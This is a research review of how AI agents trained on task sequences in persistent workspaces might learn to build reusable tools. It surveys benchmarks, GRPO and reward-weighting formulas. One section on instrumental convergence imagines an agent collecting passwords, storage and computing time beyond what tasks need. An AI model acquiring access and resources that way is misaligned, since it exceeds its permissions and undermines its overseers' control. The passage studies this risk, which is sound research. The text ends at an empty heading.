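# Task Sequences in One Persistent Workspace: Do AI Agents Learn to Invest in Reusable Tools?

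## Background: agents, resets and tools that outlast a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Developers have mostly trained and tested agents on one task at a time, with a clean computer for each. In everyday use, however, a coding assistant does many tasks in the same project, and the files it wrote for one task are still there for the next. Researchers have therefore begun to study agents on task sequences, in which an agent does several separately graded tasks in a row in a single workspace. The workspace consists of the files, applications, memory and conversation that the agent can read and change while it works.

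Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, describe a small case of what can happen in such a sequence. Their agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, messaging, a calendar and contacts. To search the contacts it writes a short Python script that fetches the records ten at a time, and it leaves the script in its home directory. On later tasks it runs the same script again. (The script also stops at 130 records, so every later task that uses it inherits that limit.)

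Suppose the agent writes the script on its first task and calls it on its fifth. Under ordinary training, the agent's work on the first task is rewarded only for completing that task. If training also rewarded the fifth task and credited part of that reward to the work done on the first, writing the script would earn reward from both. Over many repetitions, the model would probably write such scripts more often, perhaps even when the current task hardly needs one.

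### What an agent does at each step

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, define an agent in a way that covers most current systems. An agent works in a loop. At each step the model reads the history so far and either calls a tool with some arguments or finishes with an answer. After a call, the environment returns feedback, such as a search result or an error message, which is added to the history for the next step. A call may also change the environment. In their notation, executing tool *d* with arguments *u* in state *s* yields (*f*, *s′*), the feedback and the new state.

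The second half of that pair matters most for task sequences. When the agent finishes a task, the final state may contain a new file, a sent email or a changed setting. Carried state is any part of that final state that a later task can use. One kind of carried state is a reusable tool, which is a script, function or interface that the agent wrote and can call again. "Tool" more often refers to a function that a developer supplies in advance, like a search engine or a calendar. The agent in the contacts case used tools of that kind to build one of its own.

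### Reinforcement learning and the reset

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. An outcome reward depends only on whether, or how well, the agent completed the task. For example, the reward might be 1 if a repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent repaired it.

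Many recent methods turn such scores into weight changes using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, and training makes the tokens of the successes more likely and those of the failures less likely. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO uses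 the group average instead, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

The algorithm gives no separate credit to the good parts of an attempt, so lines that write a useful script and lines that are irrelevant to the task become more or less likely together, and only many comparisons can separate them. It also needs attempts that earn different rewards. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none is above the average and the group adds nothing to training. And if no attempt ever writes a reusable script, no comparison can favour writing one. The mathematics experiments in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this. Training raised accuracy when the model's sampled answers were put to a majority vote, but it did not raise the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right. Training seems to have made correct answers that the model could already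 produce more frequent.

Standard training resets the workspace to a fixed starting state before each episode. In *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues point out how much reinforcement learning in robotics relies on these resets, which in the physical world require special equipment or a person to put everything back. For software agents, a reset takes almost no effort because the system discards the old container (an isolated copy of a computer's software) and starts a new one. As Froger and colleagues note, the standard agent benchmarks reset between tasks, and agent training typically starts each task from a fresh context.

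Resets keep GRPO's comparison fair, which requires every attempt in a group to face the same problem from the same starting state. An agent that found a half-finished solution on the disk would score well for reasons unrelated to its own actions. Resets also stop one mistake, such as deleting a calendar, from spoiling every later task. And they let developers run thousands of tasks in parallel and in any order, whereas each task in a sequence has to wait for the one before it.

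Because the workspace is reset after each task, training doesn't account for a tool's later usefulness. Two attempts at the contacts task might both succeed, one by paging through the records by hand and the other by writing a general, well-tested script. Both earn a reward of 1, so both get the same advantage. If training also penalizes effort, the attempt that wrote the script can score lower. Xu and colleagues write an agent's general objective as task reward minus a weight times cost, where cost may be the number of calls, the delay or the fees. Under this objective, any extra work spent on the script only adds cost, because the reset deletes the script before it can help with another task. Training in which every task starts in a fresh workspace and earns its reward alone is single-task RL.

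Single-task RL can still encourage a model to write scripts, because a script can be worth writing for the current task alone. The contacts script, for instance, kept hundreds of lines of raw records out of the limited text that the model can read at once. Models with no training on sequences may therefore leave useful scripts behind as a by-product and reuse them in later tasks. So an agent's reuse of an old script does not establish that it wrote the script with later tasks in mind.

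Even without resets, an agent may have no direct incentive to leave the workspace useful for later tasks. Froger and colleagues point out that this was true of one version of their model, which they trained in persistent sessions but rewarded on each task only for that task's result. That version lacked downstream credit, which is reward given to the work on one task because later tasks in the sequence went well. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast. It describes task-by-task training as solving each task from scratch, while its own method trains the agent to pursue both immediate and future rewards in each episode. Methods differ in how they combine immediate and future rewards.

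### Earlier work: prompted toolmakers and linked episodes

Agents built and reused their own tools before they were trained on task sequences. The best-known early example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent for the video game Minecraft. *Voyager* prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without training any model. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program to carry it out in the game, and revised the program in response to errors. A second instance of GPT-4 checked whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the system stored the program in a skill library, a collection of reusable tools or procedures for later tasks. For each new task, it retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions fitted best.

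The library helped, though the samples were small. Over three runs, Voyager reached iron tools after an average of 21 rounds of prompting, compared with 29 without the library. One run with the library reached diamond tools, and none without it did. A further test came closer to measuring what a tool is worth after its original task ends. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks, but let it keep the library. The agent needed between 18 and 21 rounds per task with the library. Without it, the agent needed between 26 and 36 and failed one attempt. The stored programs also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which solved some of the four tasks with them and none without them.

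However, Voyager's designers made the decision to invest in reusable tools, so the agent did not have to discover that doing so was useful. They told GPT-4 in the prompt that its functions would be used again in more complex ones and should be "generic and reusable", and the surrounding software saved every program that passed the check.

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an expensive model, GPT-4, writes a Python function from three worked examples of a type of problem and tests it on three more. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then applies the function to every further problem of that type. On a puzzle about closing brackets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 20.4% when it reasoned in words to 92.2% with the tool. On finding a meeting time that suits everyone, it rose from 18.9% to 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much worse than GPT-4 at making tools.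 It failed in all five tries on three of the six problem types. On the harder types, it failed mostly because its functions were too specific to the examples it had seen.

At the time, one call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as one to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If making a tool takes *k* expensive calls, and each later problem then takes one cheap call instead of one expensive call, the tool recovers its cost once the number of problems exceeds about 1.07*k*. A tool that took six calls to make saves money from the seventh problem on, but loses money if there are only three problems. Any agent that builds tools ahead of need faces this calculation, and usually has to guess how many problems will follow. Cai and colleagues mostly avoided the guess. Their tests supplied 240 problems of each type, and for mixed streams of requests they proposed setting unfamiliar problems aside until there were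 enough to justify a new tool.

Neither system had a training signal that rewarded earlier work for later success. Research on meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn, has studied such signals. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on trials, each consisting of several episodes in the same environment, such as two runs through one maze with the target in a fixed place. The network keeps its internal memory between episodes and loses it only when a new trial begins. Training maximises reward over the whole trial. Each step in the maze carries a small penalty and reaching the target earns a point, so time spent finding the target in the first run can increase the total reward by shortening the second. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an objective spanning several episodes creates an implicit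 need to explore early.

In small mazes that the RL² agent had not seen in training, its average successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, though it sometimes forgot where the target had been and searched again. The more important limit for this report is that only the agent's memory carried over between episodes. Each episode began from a fresh starting position in an unchanged maze, and the agent could not leave a signpost or knock down a wall. RL² is therefore a precedent for rewarding early effort through later episodes, but its agent could only use that effort to gather information, while an agent with a persistent workspace can also make things.

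### Tools as instrumental subgoals

Long before language-model agents existed, writers on AI risk argued that capable systems would tend to acquire resources and other means to their goals. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described drives towards self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the more general instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. Such intermediate goals are called instrumental subgoals. The usual examples are acquiring money, computing power and access to other systems, and writing a good script is a more modest example. The thesis is still disputed, but *Instrumental Convergence?* (Gallow) tested it using decision theory and found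 that rationality favours certain kinds of choices even when an agent's desires are random, including choices that leave less to chance.

Training on task sequences offers a way to test this old argument, because it can openly reward an agent, for harmless reasons, for making things that will be useful later. The question is whether rewarded tool-building can become a general habit of gathering tools and resources. A model that has learned to write better contact scripts for one simulated phone has acquired a narrow skill. If the same model were placed in an unfamiliar company's systems and began collecting passwords, storage and computing time before any task called for them, that would suggest a general habit. Finding out which of the two a training method produces requires testing the model in workspaces, and with kinds of tools and resources, that its training did not include.

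## What persists between tasks in repositories, computers and simulated companies

Resets between tasks are often partial. One system deletes the agent's files but keeps its conversation, and another does the opposite. An agent can therefore reuse a tool later only if it stored the tool somewhere the reset leaves intact.

### Where an agent can leave something behind

The conversation history can hold anything the agent has seen or written, including the text of a script, although the agent has to write the script out again before running it. Starting a new session erases the history. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read at once (its context window), the harness, which is the software that runs the model and executes its tool calls, usually replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Summaries tend to preserve plans and general facts better than details. *Always-On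 Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that summarizing can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs.

Files in a home directory can hold notes, data, working scripts and trained models. They survive when the conversation is summarized, and also when a new one starts if the system keeps the same disk. They disappear when the system deletes the container or the agent overwrites them. A dedicated memory is a separate store with its own procedures for writing and retrieving. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from the agent's work and later returns the entries that seem most relevant. Such a store usually returns text for the model to read. Clearing or overwriting the store erases its contents, and the agent cannot use an entry that the search fails to return.

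Application data includes emails, calendar entries, stock levels and bank balances. An agent mostly changes these because a task requires it to, so they carry the consequences of earlier tasks, including mistakes. Restoring the applications erases those consequences. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, returns a virtual machine to a saved snapshot on Linux, copies a clean original on macOS and iOS, and resets the apps and device state on Android.

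The last channel is the repository, the project's own code and tests. An agent can add a helper function there or reorganize the code to make the next change easier, but checking out another version of the project erases this work. In the sequential version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Froger and colleagues restore the repository to the right starting version before each task but leave the home directory alone, so a helper function would survive if the agent saved it there instead of in the project.

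Ding and colleagues also count permissions, credentials and outside commitments as persistent state. A stored credential, for example, can still grant access after the user meant it to expire. Most of the setups below carry over notes, code or business records, so they offer little chance to observe an agent accumulating access.

### Desktop computers

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) built task sequences from OSWorld, a benchmark of separate desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Joining tasks at random often fails, because one task may close a program or delete a file that the next one needs. The researchers therefore scored ordered pairs of tasks for compatibility. They rejected pairs that could not share a session and favoured pairs in which, for instance, one task writes a file that the other reads. This produced 347 chains of two to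 four tasks.

In one version of the test, the agent receives the whole chain of tasks in a single prompt. In the other, it receives one task at a time, and the test applies each new task's setup to the desktop as the agent left it. The agent has 75 steps per task in both versions, though with a single prompt it can divide the total as it likes. GPT 5.5, the best of the four models tested in mid-2026, completed 31% of chains when it received tasks one at a time and 15% when it received them together.

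GPT 5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks in those chains. If each success were independent of the others, that rate would give about 27% completion on an even mix of two-, three- and four-task chains, so the 31% chain completion rate doesn't show that persistence did harm. Measuring the effect of persistence would require the same model's results on the same tasks done separately, but ChainWorld provides only a published OSWorld score for a different selection of tasks.

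A language model classified a sample of the failures. In 15% of those where tasks were given one at a time, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done, compared with 1% where a single prompt was used. Only 1% of the one-at-a-time failures came from writing scripts or probes instead of the required output. An agent in ChainWorld could write a script on the first task and reuse it, but it would have at most three later tasks in which to make up for the effort of writing it.

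Two other systems keep programs but reset the computer. Li (2026) observes in *PreAct* that an agent asked to add a second contact to a phone works out every tap again. When PreAct's agent first succeeds at a task, the harness compiles the run into a small program of states and transitions. Each state contains a check on the screen, such as whether the contact form is open, and each transition contains an action, such as typing a first name. The name and number become parameters, so the same program can add anyone. On later runs, the program acts without calling the model at each step and returns control to the agent if a check fails.

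These replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again. Before storing a program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the start and has the benchmark's grader confirm that it worked. Without this check, faulty programs accumulated and repeated runs got worse. The check increased the number of tasks solved by between 1.75 and 2.6 on each of three benchmarks. An ordinary user's computer has no such grader, so this check would be harder to provide there. Because the harness automatically tries to compile successful runs, the agent never has to decide whether a program is worth keeping.

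*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent S4, a system in which a task agent attempts practice tasks and a separate meta-agent studies the attempts and decides which tools to build. The meta-agent writes or revises a repository of interfaces, such as a function that edits many spreadsheet cells at once, with notes on when to use each one. The system tests each new repository on tasks hidden from the meta-agent, and repositories that score better are more likely to be chosen for further revision.

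On OSWorld V2, a harder successor to OSWorld, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 25.9% of tasks with the evolved repository, 4.7 times its rate with fixed interfaces. (The 108 tasks include 16 that were used to select the repository.) On a set of scientific applications, it succeeded on 58.6%, compared with 41.4% when it used an interface designed by people. Good reusable tools can evidently improve success rates considerably. But each task starts from its own initial state, and any temporary program that the task agent writes is lost afterwards, so that agent has no opportunity to invest in later tasks.

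### Files as memory

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses files as the main link between one part of an episode and the next. Its Coding Agent Memory Gym has four environments, for shopping, software repair, online research and machine-learning experiments. In each, the agent has a command line and a private workspace that lasts for one episode. Only the shopping environment is a task sequence in the sense used here. Each of the other three gives the agent one long task and replaces the agent's conversation partway through.

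A shop episode consists of six purchases for the same customer. In one example, the agent buys a chocolate cake mix in the first session and has to choose a matching frosting in the second. A wrong purchase ends the episode. After each correct one, the environment prompts the agent to write a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes. It then clears the browser, the cart and the conversation. The workspace, the customer's identity and the running budget remain. The new conversation includes the file's location but not its contents, so the agent must open the file to recover what it knew.

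The designers also made it hard to succeed by guessing. They generated pairs of episodes in which the later requests and product lists are identical, but the correct purchases differ because of something that happened in an earlier session. An agent that forgot that session could not tell the two episodes apart.

Training on the reward from the tasks themselves raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 11.6% to 97.1% in the shop and from 17.4% to 54.4% on average across the four environments. To test whether the files mattered, Luo and colleagues blanked them at the first change of conversation, and average success fell by 14.1 points. The shop result is weaker evidence that files help, because a rival method that learned to compress its history, without the file-based memory, reached 97.5% there.

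In the shop, the useful files are notes, such as a line recording that the cake was chocolate. A script would help little there because the agent searches and buys through separate commands. In the machine-learning environment, one agent saved a training program, repaired it after a change of conversation and used it to finish the task. But the system deletes the workspace when the episode ends, so the program could not help with another task.

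*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a second version of the gym, which kept the six-session shop, dropped online research, and added office work and website design. It also replaced task reward with on-policy distillation. A larger, fixed model scored all the text that the smaller model produced, including its notes, and training pushed the smaller model towards text that the larger one scored as likely. This method reached 100% in the shop and averaged 64.6% over the five environments, compared with 54.2% for the earlier reward-based method retrained on the same environments. So an agent can learn to keep useful files by imitating a model that already does so, without any reward from later success.

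The second version also casts some doubt on the size of the first result. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 77.3% in the new shop, against 11.6% in the old one. Luo and colleagues had revised the tool format and the reward between versions, so part of the original improvement may have come from learning to operate the interface rather than learning what to remember.

### Domains built to reward learning

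*Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience. In each of its six domains, successive tasks share a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working in that domain. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and scores higher when it needs fewer exploratory queries. The database changes after question 20, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

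The domains differ in what they carry over. In Sales Prediction, the agent forecasts demand for a furniture retailer in 12 successive years. Each year it receives only the previous year's sales from one of three stores. The workspace persists, so the agent can save the data, its analysis code and the fitted statistical model. This is one of the clearest cases in which a tool the agent builds can raise a later score, because the agent can run a program written in the first year on more data every year after that.

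In Codebase Adaptation, the agent repairs 19 faults in two Python projects, but each repair begins in a fresh container. Only the conversation or a separate memory can carry anything over. If a repair succeeds, its reward is

r = 1 − (steps used − 1) / 40,

so a repair in 11 steps earns 0.75 and one in 21 steps earns 0.5. Remembering where the relevant code is would save steps and earn more. A script would help only if the agent wrote it out again.

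To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with every task in isolation. Normalized gain is the difference in average reward, divided by the most that the system could have gained:

gain = (r<sub>with</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>without</sub>).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation kept, had an average gain of 25.4%. That is about the gain of a system that averages 0.4 in isolation and 0.55 with experience, where the maximum is 1. The system clearly learned in Sales Prediction but barely did in Codebase Adaptation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 65.1% in Sales Prediction, more than any system that only kept the full conversation. But Claude Code kept a conversation as well as the workspace, so the result doesn't isolate the value of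 saved code.

Asawa and colleagues concluded that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full conversation, but the evidence is uneven. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 produced a gain of 20.2%, compared with 20.1% for the full conversation. A third approach, maintaining a written playbook, gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the full conversation.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further restricts what carries over. Each of its 701 tasks consists of 2 to 16 subtasks in separate sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in a later one, or plan a trip for one traveller and then add others who want to share particular meals. Once a session ends, the agent can access information from it only through a memory system, which starts empty for each task. In some tests, that memory is the full text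 of earlier sessions, placed at the start of the prompt.

The best type of memory depended on the type of task. In web searches that add one condition at a time, a GPT-5-mini agent fully solved 6% of tasks when given its whole history and 28% when using BM25, a keyword search over stored records. No method completed any group travel plan. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did so badly at travel planning that *Harness the Memory* (2026) could not distinguish between types of memory there. MemoryArena can show whether an agent retains and uses information, but an agent that wrote a reusable program could carry the program forward only as text.

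### Simulated companies

Many simulated companies reset after every task. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) simulates a software firm in which the agent does office work and programming. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes the firm as having a code-hosting service, a chat system, file storage and project-management software, with language models playing the other employees. The tasks share this infrastructure, but Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, point out that each task creates or resets its own environment. A script that an agent left on the file server would therefore be gone before the next task. Hua and Lian report that EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers eight areas of business, works the same way.

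Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical firm from a real company's records, with hundreds of files visible to each employee, and wrote eight tasks based on events in its history. Every run begins from an identical copy of the firm, so the agent inherits other people's work but nothing it made in earlier runs.

Their experiment does show one drawback of letting a workspace fill up. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria when they could see everything the employee could see, and 76.7% when they had only a small set of files chosen by an expert. Nearly all the difference came from agents failing to find the right document. An agent's own old scripts could plausibly get lost in the same way, which would make them less useful as the workspace grows.

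State accumulates in *Vending-Bench* (2025), where an agent runs a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, researching products, setting prices and restocking. Stock and cash carry over from day to day, so an early purchase can affect sales much later. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a related benchmark, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the business to a simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. Newer benchmarks simulate online shops and a supermarket. These benchmarks are mostly single long tasks scored on the overall performance of the business. They reward financial investment, such as buying stock to sell later. The tools described in Vending-Bench are for running the business, and none obviously lets the agent write and keep a program.

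Luo and colleagues adapted the office-work environment in their second gym from tasks released with MiMo, a family of models from Xiaomi. In this enterprise environment, the agent reconciles evidence from business documents and company systems. Training raised Qwen3.5-4B's success there from 39.8% to 81.2%. The workspace lasts for one episode, so this training, too, gives the agent no reason to prepare the workspace for the next assignment.

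### Planted rewards and ordinary tasks

The setups that do carry state fall into two groups. CL-Bench, MemoryArena and the six-session shop are designed so that earlier experience helps. ChainWorld and the sequential benchmarks of Froger and colleagues take ordinary tasks, each solvable alone, and remove the reset between them. Both approaches are open to fair criticism. Asawa and colleagues argue that a capable model can do well on a chain of ordinary tasks without learning anything from it. Froger and colleagues reply that a sequence designed to reward learning cannot show whether persistence helps or hurts in everyday work.

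Designed task sequences and ordinary tasks both help answer whether agents learn to invest in tools. A designed sequence can show that an agent is able to benefit from reuse when reuse is useful. Only ordinary tasks can show whether the agent builds tools when nobody has arranged for them to be useful, and whether building them is worth the effort. Coding benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench fall between the two. The agent keeps extending its own code, so the repository persists and each task depends on the last. Froger and colleagues note that this rules out a direct comparison with the same tasks done separately.

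| Setup | What persists | Tasks in a sequence | Do tasks depend on each other? | Trains or tests? | Can a self-built tool raise a later score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainWorld, Siu and colleagues | Desktop and conversation | 2–4 | Sometimes, through shared files | Tests | Possibly, but few tasks remain |
| PreAct, Li | Checked programs, stored separately | Repeated tasks | No | Tests | Yes, but the harness builds it |
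| Agent S4, Agashe and colleagues | Repository written by the meta-agent | None; each task starts afresh | No | Improves software, not weights | Only the meta-agent's tools |
| Six-session shop, Luo and colleagues | Files, budget, customer | 6 | Yes | Trains, by reward or distillation | Notes can; scripts hardly |
| CL-Bench Sales Prediction, Asawa and colleagues | Code, data, fitted models | 12 | Shared hidden pattern | Tests | Yes |
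| CL-Bench Codebase Adaptation, Asawa and colleagues | Conversation or memory | 19 | Shared projects | Tests | Only if written out again |
| MemoryArena, He and colleagues | Memory system | 2–16 | Yes | Tests | Only if carried as text |
| *TheAgentCompany* | Nothing | 1 | No | Tests | No |
| WorkWorlds, Hua and Lian | Nothing the agent makes | 1 | No | Tests | No |
| *Vending-Bench* | Stock and cash | One continuing task | Decisions do | Tests | No obvious way |
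| Sequential GAIA2, Froger and colleagues | Conversation, memory, files, application data | 4–20 | Not by design | Tests; similar tasks train | Yes |
| Sequential SWE-Bench Pro, Froger and colleagues | Conversation and home directory | Up to 40 | Not by design | Tests | Yes, if saved outside the repository |

### What companies have disclosed about training

Two companies have described training of this kind in some detail. At Meta, Froger and colleagues trained a model called Muse Glimmer-30B on sequences of assistant tasks. Human annotators wrote and checked 27,000 scenarios, which the researchers arranged into 1,600 sequences of up to 50 scenarios. They trained directly on only 9,600 of the scenarios, while the rest supplied earlier session history or went unused. Researchers at the Chinese retailer JD.com trained on the first memory gym for 12,800 episodes. With university colleagues,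 they then trained models on the second gym for 6,400 episodes each. Their models were small, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

These research experiments do not show how Anthropic or OpenAI trains its models, including whether either company trains its commercial agents on task sequences. Froger and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from the outside, so if those models handle a long session well, the cause could be training on sequences or greater general ability.

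## How reward for later tasks reaches earlier work

An agent that writes a reusable tool spends effort on the current task to save effort, or avoid a failure, on later ones. Let *c* be the extra cost of building the tool, *n* the number of times the agent can expect to reuse it, and *s* the average saving each time. The tool is worth building when

*n* × *s* > *c*.

This break-even condition generalizes the calculation for Cai and colleagues' toolmakers. If ten tasks remain and each has a 30% chance of needing the tool, *n* is 3. The effort of finding the tool again and checking that it still works has to be subtracted from the saving.

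In reinforcement learning, the effort a tool takes to build and the effort it later saves matter only as far as they change the reward. In CL-Bench's code-repair domain, for instance, two extra steps in a successful repair lower the reward by 0.05, and saving four steps raises it by 0.10. Suppose an agent faces six tasks, and building a tool on the first lowers its expected reward there by 0.05 but raises its expected reward on each of the other five by 0.10. Building the tool then raises the total expected reward by 0.45, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants all six tasks done well.

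Whether training encourages this depends on the return, which is the number that the algorithm assigns to a stretch of the agent's work and tries to increase. A return can combine the reward for the current task with rewards for later ones. If the first task's own reward has weight *a*, and the rewards for the five later tasks have weights *b*<sub>2</sub> to *b*<sub>6</sub>, building the tool changes the return for the first task by

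Δ = −0.05*a* + 0.10(*b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>6</sub>).

On average, training favours building when Δ is positive. In single-task RL, *a* is 1 and every *b* is 0, so Δ is −0.05. Δ would still be −0.05 even if the tool guaranteed success on every later task.

Researchers have chosen these weights in different ways. Four of the methods (Seq-RL, Connect the Dots, SkillRise and SAGE) train on task sequences. Like GRPO, they turn returns into advantages by subtracting an average, but unlike GRPO, they don't divide by the standard deviation. Two attempts at the same task in a group therefore differ in advantage by exactly as much as they differ in return, so Δ is a fair measure of how each method treats the tool.

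### Returns that include later rewards

Seq-RL is the method that Froger and colleagues used to train Muse Glimmer-30B. Number the tasks in a sequence from 1 to *N*, and let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the reward that task *i* earns by itself. The return for the work on task *i* is

*R*<sub>i</sub> = 0.85 *r*<sub>i</sub> + 0.15 × (*r*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>N</sub>) / (*N* − *i*).

The fraction is the average reward over all later tasks. No tasks follow the last one, so *R*<sub>N</sub> = *r*<sub>N</sub>. Training used sequences of six tasks. Everything the model wrote during task *i*, including any summary of its own conversation, received *R*<sub>i</sub>.

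The task's own reward also has two parts: 0.85 for success and up to 0.15 for how well the agent's changes to the simulated phone match the required ones, so a near miss earns more than a complete failure. If *M* is the number of required changes that the agent made, *O* the number required and *E* the number of extra changes that caused a failure, then *p* = *M*/(*M* + *E*), *q* = *M*/*O*, and the second part is 0.15 × 5*pq*/(4*p* + *q*). A failed attempt that made three of four required changes, with *E* = 0, earns about 0.12.

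In the example, Seq-RL gives

Δ = −0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 = −0.0275.

Training would discourage building the tool, although it is clearly worth building. For Δ to be positive, the average gain on later tasks must be more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times the reward lost by building the tool. If that loss is 0.05, later tasks would have to gain more than 0.28 on average.

The average also largely removes the number of reuses from the calculation. In the break-even condition, a tool that helps on five tasks is worth five times as much as one that gives the same help on a single task. Seq-RL, however, gives the same downstream credit to a tool that helps on all five remaining tasks as to a tool built on the fifth task that helps only on the sixth. If the tool from the first task helps on just one of the next five, that task's reward has a weight of only 0.03. The gain on that task would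 have to be about 28 times the cost to offset it, or 1.4 in the example, which is impossible when the highest reward is 1. Froger and colleagues chose an average over a sum to keep returns on the same scale at every position, which is a reasonable aim for stable training.

Connect the Dots also averages, but it counts the current task and every later task equally. Chen and colleagues define the return for solving task *i* as

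*R*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> + *r*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>N</sub>) / (*N* − *i* + 1).

With six tasks, Δ in the example is (−0.05 + 5 × 0.10)/6 = +0.075. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the smaller of their two models, on sequences of four tasks, for which Δ is (−0.05 + 3 × 0.10)/4 = +0.0625. Δ is positive whenever the total later gain exceeds the loss from building the tool, which is the break-even condition. The method also discourages building too late. A tool built on the fifth of six tasks gives (−0.05 + 0.10)/2 = +0.025, and one built on the last gives −0.05.

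The "tool" has to be text, however. Between tasks, the only thing that the agent can carry forward is a hint, which the system adds to the prompt for the next task. The agent rewrites the hint after each task, and this rewriting has its own return:

*H*<sub>i</sub> = (*f* + *r*<sub>i+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>N</sub>) / (*N* − *i* + 1),

where *f* is a small reward for using the required format. A hint written after the first task that adds 0.10 to each of the next five raises this return by about 0.083.

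The agent has a reason to explore because its work on the task itself also receives reward from later tasks. In one of Chen and colleagues' games, the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, using four buttons whose directions are unknown. The directions change between environments but stay the same for every task within one. Pressing an unfamiliar button may waste a move or fail the first task, but it can reveal a direction that helps in all the later ones. Connect the Dots can reward the agent for that later benefit, which a return containing only the first task's result would leave out.

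In a long sequence, equal weights give each later task little influence on the return. With 100 tasks remaining, including the current one, a tool that adds 0.10 to the reward on one later task raises the return by only 0.001. Chen and colleagues suggest that discounting or a limited window of later tasks may work better at that length. They also compare their method with Orbit, which gives every part of a sequence the sum of all the sequence's rewards. The sum preserves the value of repeated use, but it also credits work on the last task with earlier successes it could not have influenced. Chen and colleagues report that this approach failed in early experiments on the frozen lake.

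### Separate credit for writing down a skill

*SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on each task into two phases. The agent first solves the task. In the second phase, called curation, it rewrites a document of skills for use on the next task. The same model does both, and only the document passes from task to task.

The solving phase receives the current reward, *r*<sub>i</sub>, and nothing from later tasks. The curation phase receives

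*C*<sub>i</sub> = 0.6 *r*<sub>i+1</sub> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> *r*<sub>i+2</sub> + … + 0.6<sup>N−i</sup> *r*<sub>N</sub>.

The reward for each task counts 0.6 times as much as the reward for the task before it. Lu and colleagues trained on sequences of three tasks. A skill document that adds 0.10 to the reward for each of the two later tasks therefore raises the return for the first curation step by 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.096.

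That figure leaves out the penalty of 0.05. The agent writes the document after the first task has ended, so the extra work can't lower that task's reward, and any improvement on later tasks favours writing the document. If the document helps on every later task, the discount changes only how strongly the reward favours writing it. This may be why the final results for the four discounts tested, from 0.3 to 0.7, were within about one percentage point of each other.

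If the agent instead lost the 0.05 while solving the task, perhaps by testing a general procedure when a quick fix would do, SkillRise would count the whole loss against the solving phase and give that phase none of the later benefit. The method thus rewards the agent for describing what it happened to learn, but gives it no direct incentive to try something on the first task for the sake of the third. Lu and colleagues separated the returns for the two phases on purpose, arguing that a single return would mix skill at solving the task with the usefulness of the document.

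### Rewarding the tool itself

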